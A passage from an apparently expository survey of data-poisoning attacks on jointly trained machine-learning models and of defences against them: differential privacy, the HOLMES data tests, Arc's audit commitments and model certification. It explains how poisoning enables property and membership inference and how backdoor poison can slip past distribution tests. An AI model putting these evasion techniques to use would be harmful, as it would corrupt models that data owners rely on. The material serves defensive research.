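$$\frac{p+t(1-p)\,q}{p+t(1-p)}.$$

The smaller $t$ is, the more effect the poison has. The attack needs inputs with uncertain labels, because if only 10% of the negative emails were spam, the filter would output "legitimate" in both cases. Chase and colleagues therefore train a set of models, look for inputs on which these disagree, and send 500 or 1,000 such inputs to the target model. A simple classifier, trained on the outputs of shadow models, then turns the target's outputs into a guess.

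The table shows how often the guess was right for models that predict high income from 1,000 census records. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Shares to tell apart | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 40% or 60% | 61% | 99% (3% poisoned) |
| Black | 10% or 25% | 55% | 97% (5% poisoned) |
| Random yes/no field | 5% or 15% | 50% | 100% (5% poisoned) |

The last row is the most surprising, because Chase and colleagues filled that field at random and it has nothing to do with income. An earlier attack without poison, but with access to the model's weights, did well on gender and race but got only 52% here. Poisoning creates a link between the field and the label where none existed. Too much poison can weaken the attack, because a model trained almost entirely on poison would reveal nothing about the honest data. In one of the email experiments, accuracy began to fall at around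 30% poison.

This attack works better against models that generalise well, although privacy leaks are usually associated with models that memorise their data. It was right every time against a tiny network with one hidden layer and 81% of the time against one with five, which had too little data to generalise as well. The attack's accuracy against the larger network rose to 92% with more shadow models and 10,000 training records instead of 1,000. Measures that only reduce overfitting could therefore make this attack easier.

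Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) needed less poison in *SNAP*. They relabel records with the property and compare the model's confidence on similar records with that of at most four shadow models. By poisoning 0.4% of a census dataset, they could tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of the records had the property. With at most eight poisoned records, they could tell with over 95% accuracy whether any record had a given property. They also tested the attack of Chase and colleagues on the share of women and report 57% accuracy with 3% poison, far below the 99% in the table. The two papers may have used different shares or training sets, but the gap suggests that the older attack's success depends a good deal on the setup.

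### Returning labels only

The owners could keep the trained model secret-shared and let the servers answer queries without revealing its weights. They could also return only the predicted label, without a confidence score. Neither measure stops the attack of Chase and colleagues, which uses only labels.

Returning only predicted labels limits membership inference at first. An existing label-only attack found only 1.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and adding the poison from *Truth Serum* reduced this to zero. With a fixed number of mislabeled copies of the target, the model often misclassifies it whether or not the correctly labeled copy is in the training data, so the attacker can't infer membership from the label.

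*Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem by choosing the number of mislabeled copies separately for each target. The attacker trains models without the target and adds mislabeled copies until these models start to misclassify it. A model that has also trained on the correctly labeled target needs more mislabeled copies before it makes the same mistake, so with this number of copies, the predicted label tends to depend on whether the target was in the training data. The attacker then queries the victim's model 64 times, on the target and some similar records, and counts the errors. Across several datasets, this attack found up to 17.5 times as many members as earlier label-only attacks. Because it needs so few queries, a query limit strict enough to prevent it would probably also interfere with ordinary use.

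### Limiting the influence of each record

Capping the number of records each owner may contribute does little against attacks that need only eight. Limiting how much a single record can change the model makes more sense, since the targeted attack works by increasing the influence of the victim's record. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by capping each record's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With a moderate cap, one mislabeled copy of the victim's record still helped the attacker, but further copies made the attack less effective.

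The moderate cap left ordinary membership inference largely intact and did nothing against the owner who poisons half the data. A cap a thousand times lower reduced the unpoisoned attack nearly to chance, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still increase the attack's success up to threefold.

Differential privacy turns the same idea into a proof. A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

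$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\epsilon$ means that no single record changes the outcome much, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The bound applies to every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs containing many poisoned records. Whatever records an attacker submits, they are the same in $D_1$ and $D_2$, which still differ only in the victim's record.

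The definition also limits membership inference directly. Let $D_1$ contain the victim's record, and let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The left side is the attacker's detection rate, and the probability on the right is the attacker's false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with negligible $\delta$, no attacker can find more than 0.27% of members if $\epsilon$ is 1, or about 2% if $\epsilon$ is 3. Without this protection, the poisoning attack found 59%. At $\epsilon=8$, a common setting in experiments, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing at this false-positive rate, although real attacks may find far fewer members than the bound allows.

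The usual method computes a gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total in each training step. On easy data it costs little accuracy. *SoK* reports results for a small network trained by two servers under MPC:

| Dataset | No privacy or cryptography | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=3$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
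| Fashion-MNIST | 86.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 82.7% |

Computing time is a bigger problem. The servers took 6.5 seconds to process a batch of 500 records without differential privacy and 1,237 seconds with it. At that rate, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST images would take about 41 hours instead of 13 minutes. Most of the slowdown comes from handling records one at a time, and shrinking the gradients then doubles the time. *SoK* notes that faster methods exist for ordinary training but nobody has yet adapted them to MPC.

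Adding noise takes little extra time, but no server may know all of the noise, because that server could then subtract it from the finished model. Each server can add its own noise, enough to protect the records even if the others remove theirs. With two servers, this lowered accuracy by at most one further percentage point. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), the owners hold different fields about the same people, and the servers create secret-shared noise before training starts. They also save time by running only part of the model under MPC. A different approach adds noise to the vote of several separately trained models.

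Differential privacy protects single records, and the protection weakens quickly for larger groups of records. For a person with 20 records in the data, $\epsilon$ is effectively 20 times as large. The owners could limit each person's total influence instead, but *SoK* found no established way to do this when many people's records are in one hidden dataset.

By the same calculation, differential privacy gives almost no protection against property inference. Changing the share of women among 1,000 honest census records from 40% to 60% means changing 200 records, so even $\epsilon=1$ for a single record becomes 200. Chase and colleagues therefore state that differential privacy gives no guarantee against their attack, and they expect it to help only if it also makes the model less accurate. It does help in one case from *SNAP*, where the attacker tries to learn whether a rare property occurs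 at all. If only one honest record has the property, the attacker is in effect trying to learn whether that record is in the data, so the bound for single records applies.

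## Testing hidden datasets before training: HOLMES

Differential privacy takes effect during training, but the owners can also test each other's data beforehand and refuse to train if something looks wrong. The simplest such test is a range check, which proves that a hidden value lies between two public limits, for example that an age is between 0 and 120.

Shares and commitments usually hold whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so there are no negative numbers. An age of −3 becomes $p-3$, which is enormous. An owner can prove that a hidden number is small by writing it in binary. Seven bits cover the numbers from 0 to 127, so for an age $x$ the owner commits to seven bits and proves that

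$$b_i(b_i-1)=0\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad x=b_0+2b_1+4b_2+\dots+64b_6.$$

The first equation holds only if $b_i$ is 0 or 1. The owner then does the same for $120-x$, because seven bits alone would also allow ages from 121 to 127. For an age of 37, the bits are 0100101 for $x = 37$ and 1010011 for $120-x = 83$. For an age of 125, the first proof works, but $120-125$ wraps around to $p-5$, which is too large for seven bits.

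Range checks catch typing errors, wrong units and absurd values, and similar proofs can limit the size of a model update. But a range check would accept a dataset in which everyone is 119 years old. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests whole distributions, for instance whether the average age is close to 50. The tests are mainly meant to find poor or biased data, because European law holds organisations responsible for their models' errors and discrimination, but they might also expose an attacker.

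### From loading the data to the final test

The owners run HOLMES themselves, with malicious security even if all but one of them collude. Each owner first secret-shares its dataset for the MPC and separately commits to the same data for zero-knowledge proofs. The owners reveal which tests they want only after these steps, because an owner who knew the tests earlier could adjust its data to pass them. An owner who disconnects after seeing the tests and blames the network has to use the same data on the next attempt. These commitments are for the checks before training, and using commitments for audits after training requires additional mechanisms.

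A cheat could load clean data into the proofs and poisoned data into the MPC, so the next step is a consistency check. The owner has also loaded a random number $r$ in both places. The owners now jointly draw a random number $\beta$, and the MPC computes

$$\rho=r+x_1\beta+x_2\beta^2+\dots+x_N\beta^N$$

from the shares of the owner's $N$ values. The owner proves that its committed values give the same $\rho$. The random $r$ masks the sum, so $\rho$ reveals nothing about the records.

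Suppose an owner working modulo 17 shares the values 5 and 9 but commits to 5 and 8. If $\beta$ is 3, the sums without $r$ are 5·3 + 9·9 = 96 and 5·3 + 8·9 = 87, or 11 and 2 modulo 17, so the check fails. Two different lists of $N$ values can give the same sum for at most $N$ choices of $\beta$. The prime in HOLMES is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, so a cheat with 100,000 values would go undetected about twice in a hundred trillion attempts. The check is very fast because it only adds shares and multiplies them by public numbers.

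Each pair of owners then exchanges zero-knowledge proofs about their datasets. This completes any test that concerns only one dataset, but a test on several datasets also needs a small calculation in MPC. For example, two banks might want to know whether their telemarketing calls last about equally long on average. Each bank proves the mean and variance of its own call lengths, and the MPC uses these in a t-test to compare the means. The MPC therefore works on four hidden numbers instead of every call. Training goes ahead only if all owners accept the results.

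### Proving a result instead of computing it together

An owner knows its own records, so it can compute a statistic on its own machine and then prove to the others that the result is right. This is often easier than computing the statistic on hidden data. For example, the values 10, 11 and 13 sum to 34 and have a mean of about 11.33. Computing that mean on hidden numbers would require a division. The owner can instead enter 1133, the mean in hundredths, and prove that 3·1133 ≤ 100·34 < 3·1134, which takes only multiplications and range checks.

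The owners could check such results inside the MPC, but then every owner would take part in checking every dataset. Suppose there are $t$ owners with equally large datasets, and the tests on one dataset take $C$ multiplications. If the owners agree on the same tests, the MPC needs $C\cdot t$ multiplications. In protocols like SPDZ, the work of preparing each multiplication also grows with the number of owners, so the waiting time is of order $C\cdot t^2$. If every owner wants different tests, the MPC needs $C\cdot t^2$ multiplications and the waiting time is of order $C\cdot t^3$.

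In HOLMES, each owner proves its results to the $t-1$ other owners and checks their proofs. Pairs do this in parallel, so the waiting time is of order $C\cdot t$, even if all the tests differ. For ten owners, the three formulas give $100C$, $1{,}000C$ and $10C$. The ten owners still exchange 90 sets of proofs, and the total work grows with the square of the number of owners, but they split it among ten machines.

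### A chi-squared test by hand

Pearson's chi-squared test checks whether a dataset fits a known distribution. Suppose the census says that 50% of adults are under 40, 30% are between 40 and 64, and 20% are older. A hospital with 100 patients should then have about 50, 30 and 20 in these groups (buckets), but it has 40, 33 and 27. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

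$$\frac{(40-50)^2}{50}+\frac{(33-30)^2}{30}+\frac{(27-20)^2}{20}=2+0.3+2.45=4.75.$$

With three buckets, this sum exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. The hospital's sum is below that threshold, so the hospital passes. With 35, 35 and 30 patients, the sum would be 10.33 and the hospital would fail.

In HOLMES, the owner proves for each record which bucket it belongs to without revealing the bucket. The owner does this with a row of hidden bits, one per bucket, in which a single bit is 1, and then adds up the rows to count the records in each bucket. This takes little computation for three buckets. But testing age groups and income groups separately would not reveal that all the young people in a dataset are rich. To detect this, the owners have to count combinations of attributes, and five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. Every record then needs 100,000 hidden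 bits, so 100,000 records need ten billion. Chang and colleagues put the time for a test of this size at about 100,000 seconds, more than a day.

### Replacing the buckets with random signs

HOLMES avoids the buckets by using a sketch, a short summary of the data from which the owners can estimate the test result. To make this possible, Chang and colleagues first drop the divisions from the chi-squared test and add up only the squared differences. In the hospital's case the differences are −10, 3 and 7, and their squares add up to 158. This changes the threshold, but anyone can compute the new one from the public distribution.

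Random signs can estimate such a sum of squares. Give each difference a random plus or minus, add them up and square the total. Apart from reversing all the signs, which leaves the square unchanged, there are four ways to do this:

| Signs | Total | Square |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 0 | 0 |
| +, +, − | −14 | 196 |
| +, −, + | −6 | 36 |
| −, +, + | 20 | 400 |

The squares average exactly 158. With many buckets there are too many patterns to try them all, but the average over a few hundred random ones is close to the exact value. HOLMES uses 200 random patterns, which Chang and colleagues found to give an error of about a tenth.

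The owner can compute these totals without counting the records in each bucket. It keeps 200 running totals, one for each pattern, and each record raises or lowers every total by 1, depending on the sign of the record's bucket in that total's pattern. The MPC adds up the owners' totals and subtracts the totals expected under the public distribution. The work per record is the same for 100 buckets as for 100,000.

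The signs must come from a formula, because if they were in a table, the owner would have to hide which one it looked up, and that would take as much work as hiding the bucket. HOLMES uses the Legendre pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In its simplest form, the function adds the key to the bucket's number and outputs +1 if the result is a square modulo $p$, and −1 otherwise. Modulo 17, the squares are 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. With the key 5, buckets 1, 2 and 3 become 6, 7 and 8, so their signs are −, − and +.

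This function suits zero-knowledge proofs because its result is easy to verify. To show that 8 is a square, the owner enters 5 as its hidden root, since 5·5 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. To show that 6 is not a square, the owner multiplies it by 3, a known non-square, and gets 18, which is 1 modulo 17. Since 1 is a square, 6 cannot be. HOLMES uses a slightly more complicated version that takes eight inputs or multiplications per sign. The owners draw the keys together after loading the data, so nobody can pick records whose signs cancel.

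The shortcut compares data only with a public distribution, so two banks cannot use it to directly compare combinations of attributes in their datasets. Dropping the divisions also gives rare buckets less weight, so a small cluster of strange records in an otherwise almost empty bucket stands out less. Ten extra records in a bucket add 20 to the ordinary chi-squared sum if the expected count is 5, but only 0.2 if it is 500. In HOLMES, they add 100 in both cases.

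### How fast it is

Chang and colleagues compared HOLMES with three alternatives: MPC among all owners, separate two-party MPC for each pair of owners, and Spartan, a proof system in which an owner writes one proof that everybody can check. The table gives the times in seconds for 100,000 records per owner. The range check allows 256 values, and the sketch covers four attributes with ten values each.

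| Test | Owners | HOLMES | MPC among all | MPC in pairs | Spartan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | 2 | 3.4 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 30.4 |
| Range check | 10 | 30.6 | 2,566 | 145.3 | 31.5 |
| Sketch | 2 | 57.9 | 2,074 | 2,074 | 2,610 |
| Sketch | 10 | 521.9 | 90,982 | 6,955 | 2,651 |

HOLMES has the largest speed advantage over MPC among all owners when there are many owners. Spartan's running time hardly depends on the number of owners, and Chang and colleagues expect it to become faster than HOLMES on this range check at 11 owners. They ran these benchmarks on dummy records consisting only of ones, which should not distort the times because running time does not depend on the data. They extrapolated some of the slowest results from smaller runs.

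The paper's summary gives a speedup of more than 10 times for classical tests, but in the detailed results HOLMES is 5 to 11 times faster than MPC on histograms and only two to three times faster on means and variances. The summary also gives a speedup of up to 10⁴ times for tests on several attributes. That figure compares the sketch with ordinary bucket counting, both in zero-knowledge proofs, for four attributes with 25 values each. It is an estimate because the time for bucket counting is extrapolated.

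A more realistic trial used a public dataset of 41,188 telemarketing records from a bank, with 21 attributes. Chang and colleagues gave each simulated bank that many records and chose tests that banks might want. Two banks finished in 29 seconds, whereas secure training can take hours. Range checks on all attributes took 5.4 seconds, and a joint test of age, job, education and marital status, with 37,500 buckets, took 22.3 seconds. Comparing call lengths took 0.12 seconds, and the consistency check took less than 0.01 seconds. For two to ten banks, HOLMES was between 77 and 264 times faster than running the tests in MPC among all the banks. Chang and colleagues ran similar trials on healthcare and online auction data.

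### Poisoned data that passes

Chang and colleagues measured how much bad data the tests tolerate by altering records at random, changing one value by 1 each time. On 40,000 simulated values, the chi-squared tests, including the sketch, failed once about 5% of the records in the tested dataset had changed. Tests of the mean failed at about 10% and a test of the variance at about 13%. On the telemarketing data, alterations sometimes made a dataset look better at first, because if its mean started below that of the honest data, raising some values brought the two means closer.

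These are random errors, not attacks. Chang and colleagues did not train a model on the altered data or run any backdoor, targeted or clean-label attacks. They also took the reference distribution for the chi-squared tests from the dataset itself, whereas real owners would have to find one elsewhere. The 5% figure therefore does not establish how much poison HOLMES detects.

A planned attack can be much harder to detect than random errors. In Chaudhari and colleagues' backdoor attack on all ten digits, an owner with about 3,000 images added 100 marked images with a wrong label. If all 100 are labeled 7, the owner has about a third too many 7s, and a chi-squared test on the labels would detect the excess, at least if honest owners have an even mix of digits. But the owner can remove 100 real 7s to make room. Its label counts are then the same as before, and the model still trains on 100 poisoned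 images.

The trigger is easier to catch here because the corner pixel is black in every clean image. A range check that allows only black there would catch any marked image. However, someone would have to request that check, and an attacker could instead choose a pixel in the middle of the picture, where clean images vary. The trigger on the census data, a capital loss of 1, passes any sensible range check and would probably fall in the same histogram bucket as 0.

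The sketch's error can hide even a cluster of poisoned records in one bucket. If a bank's 41,188 records come from the reference distribution, random variation alone brings the sum of squares to almost 41,000. Fifty extra records in one bucket add about 2,500, which is less than the sketch's error of about a tenth of the sum. HOLMES can also save time by testing a random sample. That should still reveal a badly skewed dataset, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two of the fifty poisoned records.

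Clean-label poison is even harder to detect because its labels are correct and its pixel changes are so small that most values stay in the same buckets.

Claims about HOLMES's protection against poisoning became more cautious over time. In the first version of *HOLMES*, Chen, Sotiraki and colleagues (2021) wrote that owners may defend against many biasing and poisoning attacks with statistical tests. The 2023 paper, by the same five people, presents the tests mainly as a check on data quality and offers no formal guarantee against attackers. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues state that distribution testing cannot detect input poisoning, by which they mean small changes to the inputs. They add that such attacks are ineffective in some settings, such as federated learning, but this offers little reassurance to owners who pool their records.

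HOLMES does make crude attacks harder. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the owner who labelled every picture "frog" would fail any test of the labels. A bank that flips most of its labels in one direction would probably fail too. Reversing the sign of every target value in Helen can be harder to detect, because the mean, variance and histogram stay the same if the values lie symmetrically around zero. A test of features and targets together could catch the reversal, but it needs a public distribution that shows how they are related, and the owners are training the model largely to learn that relationship.

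### Choosing the tests

Every test reveals whether an owner's data passed, which is one bit of information. Chang and colleagues give the example of a medical study in which the average effectiveness of a drug is 0.9. A competitor who should not know this can request a test for a mean of 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until one passes. If a test instead shows whether the mean is above a given value, seven tests can identify one of a hundred possible values. An owner who wants to know the share of negative emails in a competitor's dataset might then request a few tests instead of using the poisoning attack of Chase and colleagues.

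Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or allowing only those on an agreed list. For instance, checking that the average age is below 150 reveals nothing sensitive, but it also catches almost nothing. In general, the more closely a test constrains the data, the less room it leaves an attacker, but the more it leaks about an honest owner's data. An agreed list also lets an attacker see the possible tests before loading any data, which undoes much of the benefit of revealing the tests late.

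HOLMES lets the owners choose the tests, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose them. They encourage other developers to add checks against poisoning, for example from robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few bad values cannot change much.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) cites HOLMES and deals with attesting distributional properties of a model's training data. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) gives a protocol in which an untrusted party can prove almost any property of an unknown distribution, as long as a computer could efficiently decide it from a full description of the distribution. The verifier needs fewer samples than it would to repeat the analysis, but it still needs some, and owners in MPC cannot draw samples from each other's hidden records. Even with more provable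 properties to choose from, the owners would still have to work out which one would rule out a backdoor.

### Honest owners with unusual data

A children's hospital would fail a test against the national age distribution even if its records were accurate. The other parties would learn only that it failed, so they would have to either trust the hospital's explanation or exclude it.

Large datasets make this problem worse, because chi-squared tests become more sensitive as the number of records grows. Suppose a bank's customers fall into the three age groups from the earlier example in shares of 49%, 30.5% and 20.5%, instead of 50%, 30% and 20%. With 100 customers, the bank would pass the test. With 41,188, the chi-squared sum is about 16.8, far above the limit of 5.99, so the bank fails even though no share is off by more than one percentage point.

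Some honest owners fail by chance. If ten owners each take one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, even if all their data come from the right distribution. Because the threshold is a public number, the owners could instead set it by how large a deviation they will accept. The bank above would then pass, but a poisoner with a large dataset could also add hundreds of poisoned records without failing.

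Owners often train together because some of them have unusual data, such as records of rare diseases. A test that requires every dataset to look alike would reject the owners whose data would add the most, and an attacker could still pass it by copying the expected distribution.

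## Committing to data and auditing it later: Arc

Tests before training can only detect problems that someone anticipated. A bank may discover a backdoor months later, after the joint model has let a series of suspicious transfers through. By then the servers have usually deleted their shares of the training data. If the bank asks every owner to submit its dataset again for an investigation, the poisoner can submit a clean one.

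Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that even a trusted auditor couldn't tell the difference without having followed the whole training process. The servers could keep their shares instead, but they would have to store and periodically refresh them for as long as anyone might want an audit. Arc, the system Lycklama and colleagues built, lets the servers delete everything. The owners keep their own datasets, and short commitments later show whether an owner has brought back the same dataset.

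### From training to audit

Besides data owners and servers, Arc has model owners, who receive the finished model, and clients, who send it queries. Each phase can use a different set of servers.

In training, each data owner shares its dataset with the servers and sends them a commitment to it. The servers check that the two match. They then train the model with random numbers they draw together, and commit to both the numbers and the model. The random numbers matter because someone who controls the order of the training records can manipulate a model without changing the records themselves. The servers jointly sign the list of commitments, and each data owner checks that its own commitment is on the list and adds a signature. The model owner gets the model and the signed list, which serves as a receipt.

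To request a prediction, a client identifies the model by its commitment. The model owner shares the model with the servers, which check it against that commitment, compute the prediction, and commit to the client's input and the prediction. The servers and the model owner also sign these commitments. The client checks the signatures and keeps a receipt that links the prediction to the model and the original datasets.

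To request an audit, the client presents this receipt and chooses a function from an agreed list. The servers verify the signatures, starting with the latest. The client then shares its input and answer again, the model owner shares the model, and the data owners share their datasets. The servers check these against the receipt, run the function in MPC, and reveal the result only to the client. The servers learn which function the client chose and, if a check fails, which party failed it.

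A poisoner might disconnect to avoid the audit. Most training protocols don't reveal which party disconnected, so Arc requires an audit protocol that does. Any penalty would have to come from a contract between the owners. The contract would also need to allow for honest failures, because a hospital that has since deleted one patient's record can no longer reproduce its dataset and would fail the check.

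Only a client who received a prediction can have it audited. This keeps outsiders from using audits to learn about the data, although the results can still leak some information, and Lycklama and colleagues advise choosing the audit functions carefully. The rule also lets some attackers avoid audits. If a corrupt bank itself runs a launderer's transfer through the model, it holds the client's receipt and has no reason to use it. An owner who poisons the model to learn whose records it was trained on wouldn't ask for an audit either.

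### Checking shares against a short commitment

HOLMES compares two copies of a dataset by evaluating a polynomial at a random point. Arc uses the same idea, but its commitment has a fixed length, and new servers can check it long after training.

Suppose an owner's dataset consists of the values 3, 12 and 6. Arc treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

$$g(z)=3z+12z^2+6z^3,$$

and the owner commits to $g$. At the audit, the owner shares 10, 2 and 5 instead. Once the shares are in place, the servers draw a random number $\beta$, say 3. Working modulo 17, they compute 10·3 + 2·9 + 5·27 = 183, which is 13. The owner now has to prove that its committed polynomial also equals 13 at this point. But $g(3)$ is 279, or 7 modulo 17, so the owner cannot.

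The two polynomials agree at 0, 2 and 5 and differ at the other 14 points. No other three replacement values would give the cheat more points of agreement, because the difference between the polynomials has degree at most three and so at most three roots. In general, the chance of escaping detection is at most the number of values divided by the prime. Arc's prime has about 250 bits, so even with 150 million values the chance is below one in $10^{60}$.

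As in HOLMES, the owner adds a random number on both sides to mask the result.

The fixed length comes from a type of commitment called KZG, after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Someone picks a secret number $\alpha$ and publishes disguised versions of $\alpha$, $\alpha^2$, $\alpha^3$ and so on, as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points and multiply them by known numbers, but nobody can work out $\alpha$ from them. The commitment is a disguised version of $g(\alpha)$, which the owner computes by combining the published points. It is a single point however many values the dataset has.

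To prove that $g(3)=7$, the owner uses the fact that $g(z)-7$ is then divisible by $z-3$. Modulo 17, the quotient is $q(z)=6z^2+13z+8$. The owner sends a disguised version of $q(\alpha)$, and the servers check that

$$q(\alpha)\,(\alpha-3)=g(\alpha)-7$$

without seeing any of the numbers. If the owner claims 13 instead of 7, the division leaves a remainder of 11 and the owner has no quotient to send.

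Whoever picks $\alpha$ has to destroy it, since an owner who knew it could make its commitment fit a different dataset. Lycklama and colleagues suggest generating $\alpha$ in MPC or letting the auditor generate it. If the auditor does, everyone has to trust the auditor not to pass it to one of the owners.

### Hashes and Pedersen commitments

Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc's check with two older methods. In one, the owner commits to its data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. The servers then have to recompute the hash from the shares, which takes a lot of communication in MPC because hash functions are designed to scramble their input.

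The other method comes from Cerebro, an earlier system for collaborative learning that can audit only one owner's dataset at a time. It uses Pedersen commitments, which anyone can add up to get a commitment to the sum of the committed values. The servers combine all the shared values into one random sum, commit to it, and compare the result with the same combination of the stored commitments. The check is fairly quick, but every value needs its own commitment, including every weight of the finished model, and the servers have to compute those in MPC.

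The table shows how long a complete training run takes between three servers on a fast local network, with malicious security, and how much time each method adds. Many of these figures are extrapolations from shorter runs.

| Model and data | Training | Arc adds | Hashing adds | Pedersen adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 14.7 minutes | 14.4 seconds | 16.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
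| Small image network, MNIST | 14.6 hours | 3.9 minutes | 5.6 hours | 22.6 hours |
| Larger image network, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 days | 13.3 minutes | 19.1 hours | 1.3 weeks |
| BERT, a language model, on 2,500 examples | 4.2 weeks | 28.9 minutes | 2.9 days | 38.2 weeks |

Arc is much faster than both, but hashing would be tolerable for training alone. Hashing adds about 15% to the CIFAR-10 run and 10% to the BERT run, and owners who can wait four weeks for a model can probably wait three more days.

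On a simulated long-distance network, hashing takes more than thirty hours for a single prediction by the CIFAR-10 network, while Arc's extra work takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, depending on the model. This is still at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, and clients have to wait for it every time because nobody knows in advance which predictions will look suspicious. Between 35% and 66% of the extra time is spent converting shares, since the servers train in 64-bit arithmetic and the commitments require arithmetic modulo a much larger prime. The servers could convert and check the model once and then reuse it.

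A client stores about the same amount per prediction with Arc (720 bytes) as with hashing (608 bytes). These figures depend on the number of owners but not on the size of the data or the model. With Pedersen commitments, the client needs 5 GB for the CIFAR-10 network and 11 GB for BERT, and uses far more bandwidth.

### What an audit can look for

Arc can in principle run any function of the training data, the model, the client's input and the answer. Lycklama and colleagues implemented five:

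| Audit function | Question |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the answer stay the same if the input changes slightly at random? |
| Fairness | Does the answer stay the same for people whom the model should treat alike? |
| Kernel-SHAP | Which features of the input influenced the answer most? |
| KNN-Shapley | Which training records support the answer? |
| Camel | Which owner's data is responsible for the answer? |

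KNN-Shapley and Camel are the most directly relevant to poisoning because they trace an answer back to particular records or to an owner. KNN-Shapley finds training records whose representations in the model are similar to that of the client's input, and scores them by whether their labels match the answer. It reveals more information than Camel, which only flags owners.

Kernel-SHAP might expose a trigger. For example, it could show that the number of cents determined how the model classified a large transfer, which would give a bank reason to investigate. But the function replaces various combinations of features with values from the training data and runs the model on every record for each combination. With 100 combinations and a dataset the size of the 41,188 telemarketing records used to test HOLMES, that would require more than four million predictions in MPC.

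The robustness check is less informative about poisoning and could even be falsely reassuring. If a backdoor works reliably, the model may keep giving the attacker's answer when the input changes slightly.

The experiments in *Holding Secrets Accountable* measure the resources that the first four functions use on ordinary models. None of these models is poisoned, so the experiments don't show how often an audit would detect poisoning.

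### The same data can still be bad

As in Helen, a commitment proves that the data hasn't changed, but not that it is good. A hospital that commits to mislabelled scans will pass every check in Arc, both in training and in the audit, but it can't bring back the correct labels when someone asks. This may deter a poisoner who expects the audit function to catch them, but is unlikely to deter one who expects to fool it.

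Commitments to models have a similar weakness. A company that wants to sell a model without revealing it can commit to the model and prove in zero knowledge that it reaches a certain accuracy on an auditor's data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can pass this audit and still perform badly if the company knows the audit data in advance. By choosing the training data to suit the audit, they obtained a model that was certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same source. The training and the proofs were correct, and common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly failed to detect the manipulation.

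The main experiments used decision trees on tables of personal data, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, several because they allow public test data or don't specify when the company can see it. The schemes prove a fact about one dataset, but buyers care about how the model performs on other data. Luck and colleagues do not claim that the cryptography is wrong.

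### Definitions that cover fresh data

Luck and colleagues propose a security definition with four requirements. A company with a good enough model should nearly always pass (completeness). The company must not be able to change the model after committing to it (binding). The auditor should learn nothing about the model except that it meets the standard (zero knowledge). These three are close to the usual requirements for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

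The new definition, relaxed knowledge soundness, requires that a model that falls clearly short on the underlying distribution nearly always fail the audit, whatever the company does. It has to allow some slack because the auditor sees only a finite sample.

Their protocol meets the definition by changing the order of events. The company commits to its model, then the auditor draws fresh test data, and only then does the company prove its accuracy on that data. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and passes any model whose error on $n$ fresh samples is at most $t+\delta$. The probability of failing a model with a true error of $t$ or less, or of passing one with a true error above $t+2\delta$, is in each case at most

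$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With a target of 5%, a $\delta$ of two percentage points and 10,000 samples, this is less than 0.1%. The auditor can then be confident that a certified model's true error is no more than 9%. To lower that limit to 7%, the auditor needs 40,000 samples.

The company sees the samples during the audit, so the auditor can't use them again. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for each audit, hiding the test data with MPC, or auditing the model continuously on real queries.

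In their setting the attacker is the company that supplies the model, whereas in joint training the attacker is one of the data owners. Arc is not among the nine schemes, and its audits already follow the safer order, because the owners commit to their data long before a client questions a prediction. But if the owners judge their joint model on a well-known benchmark, a poisoner can know that benchmark too.

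Fresh samples also don't reveal a backdoor, because ordinary samples don't contain the trigger. The backdoored model that Chaudhari and colleagues trained to tell 1s from 7s would have received a certificate for 98% accuracy without any cheating.

### Signatures from the data's source

An owner could also prove where its data came from. For example, a hospital's scanner could sign each image when it takes it, using a key that the hospital cannot extract. The hospital would share and commit to its images as before, and prove in zero knowledge that each one carries a valid signature from a recognised scanner. The other owners would learn nothing else about the images. Cryptographers call such data authenticated or certified inputs.

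This would stop an owner from inventing or altering records. Adding a white pixel to the corner of an image would invalidate the signature, as would the tiny pixel changes in a clean-label attack.

Signatures can also prevent copying. Luck and colleagues note that a company can weaken a person's differential privacy protection by including several copies of their record, and still prove that it followed the private training algorithm exactly. They suggest that people sign their own records, each with a separate key, so that the company can prove it has used no record twice. This would also hinder the membership attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which relies on repeated copies. Luck and colleagues leave open how to make the scheme efficient and whether it would withstand other kinds of forged data.

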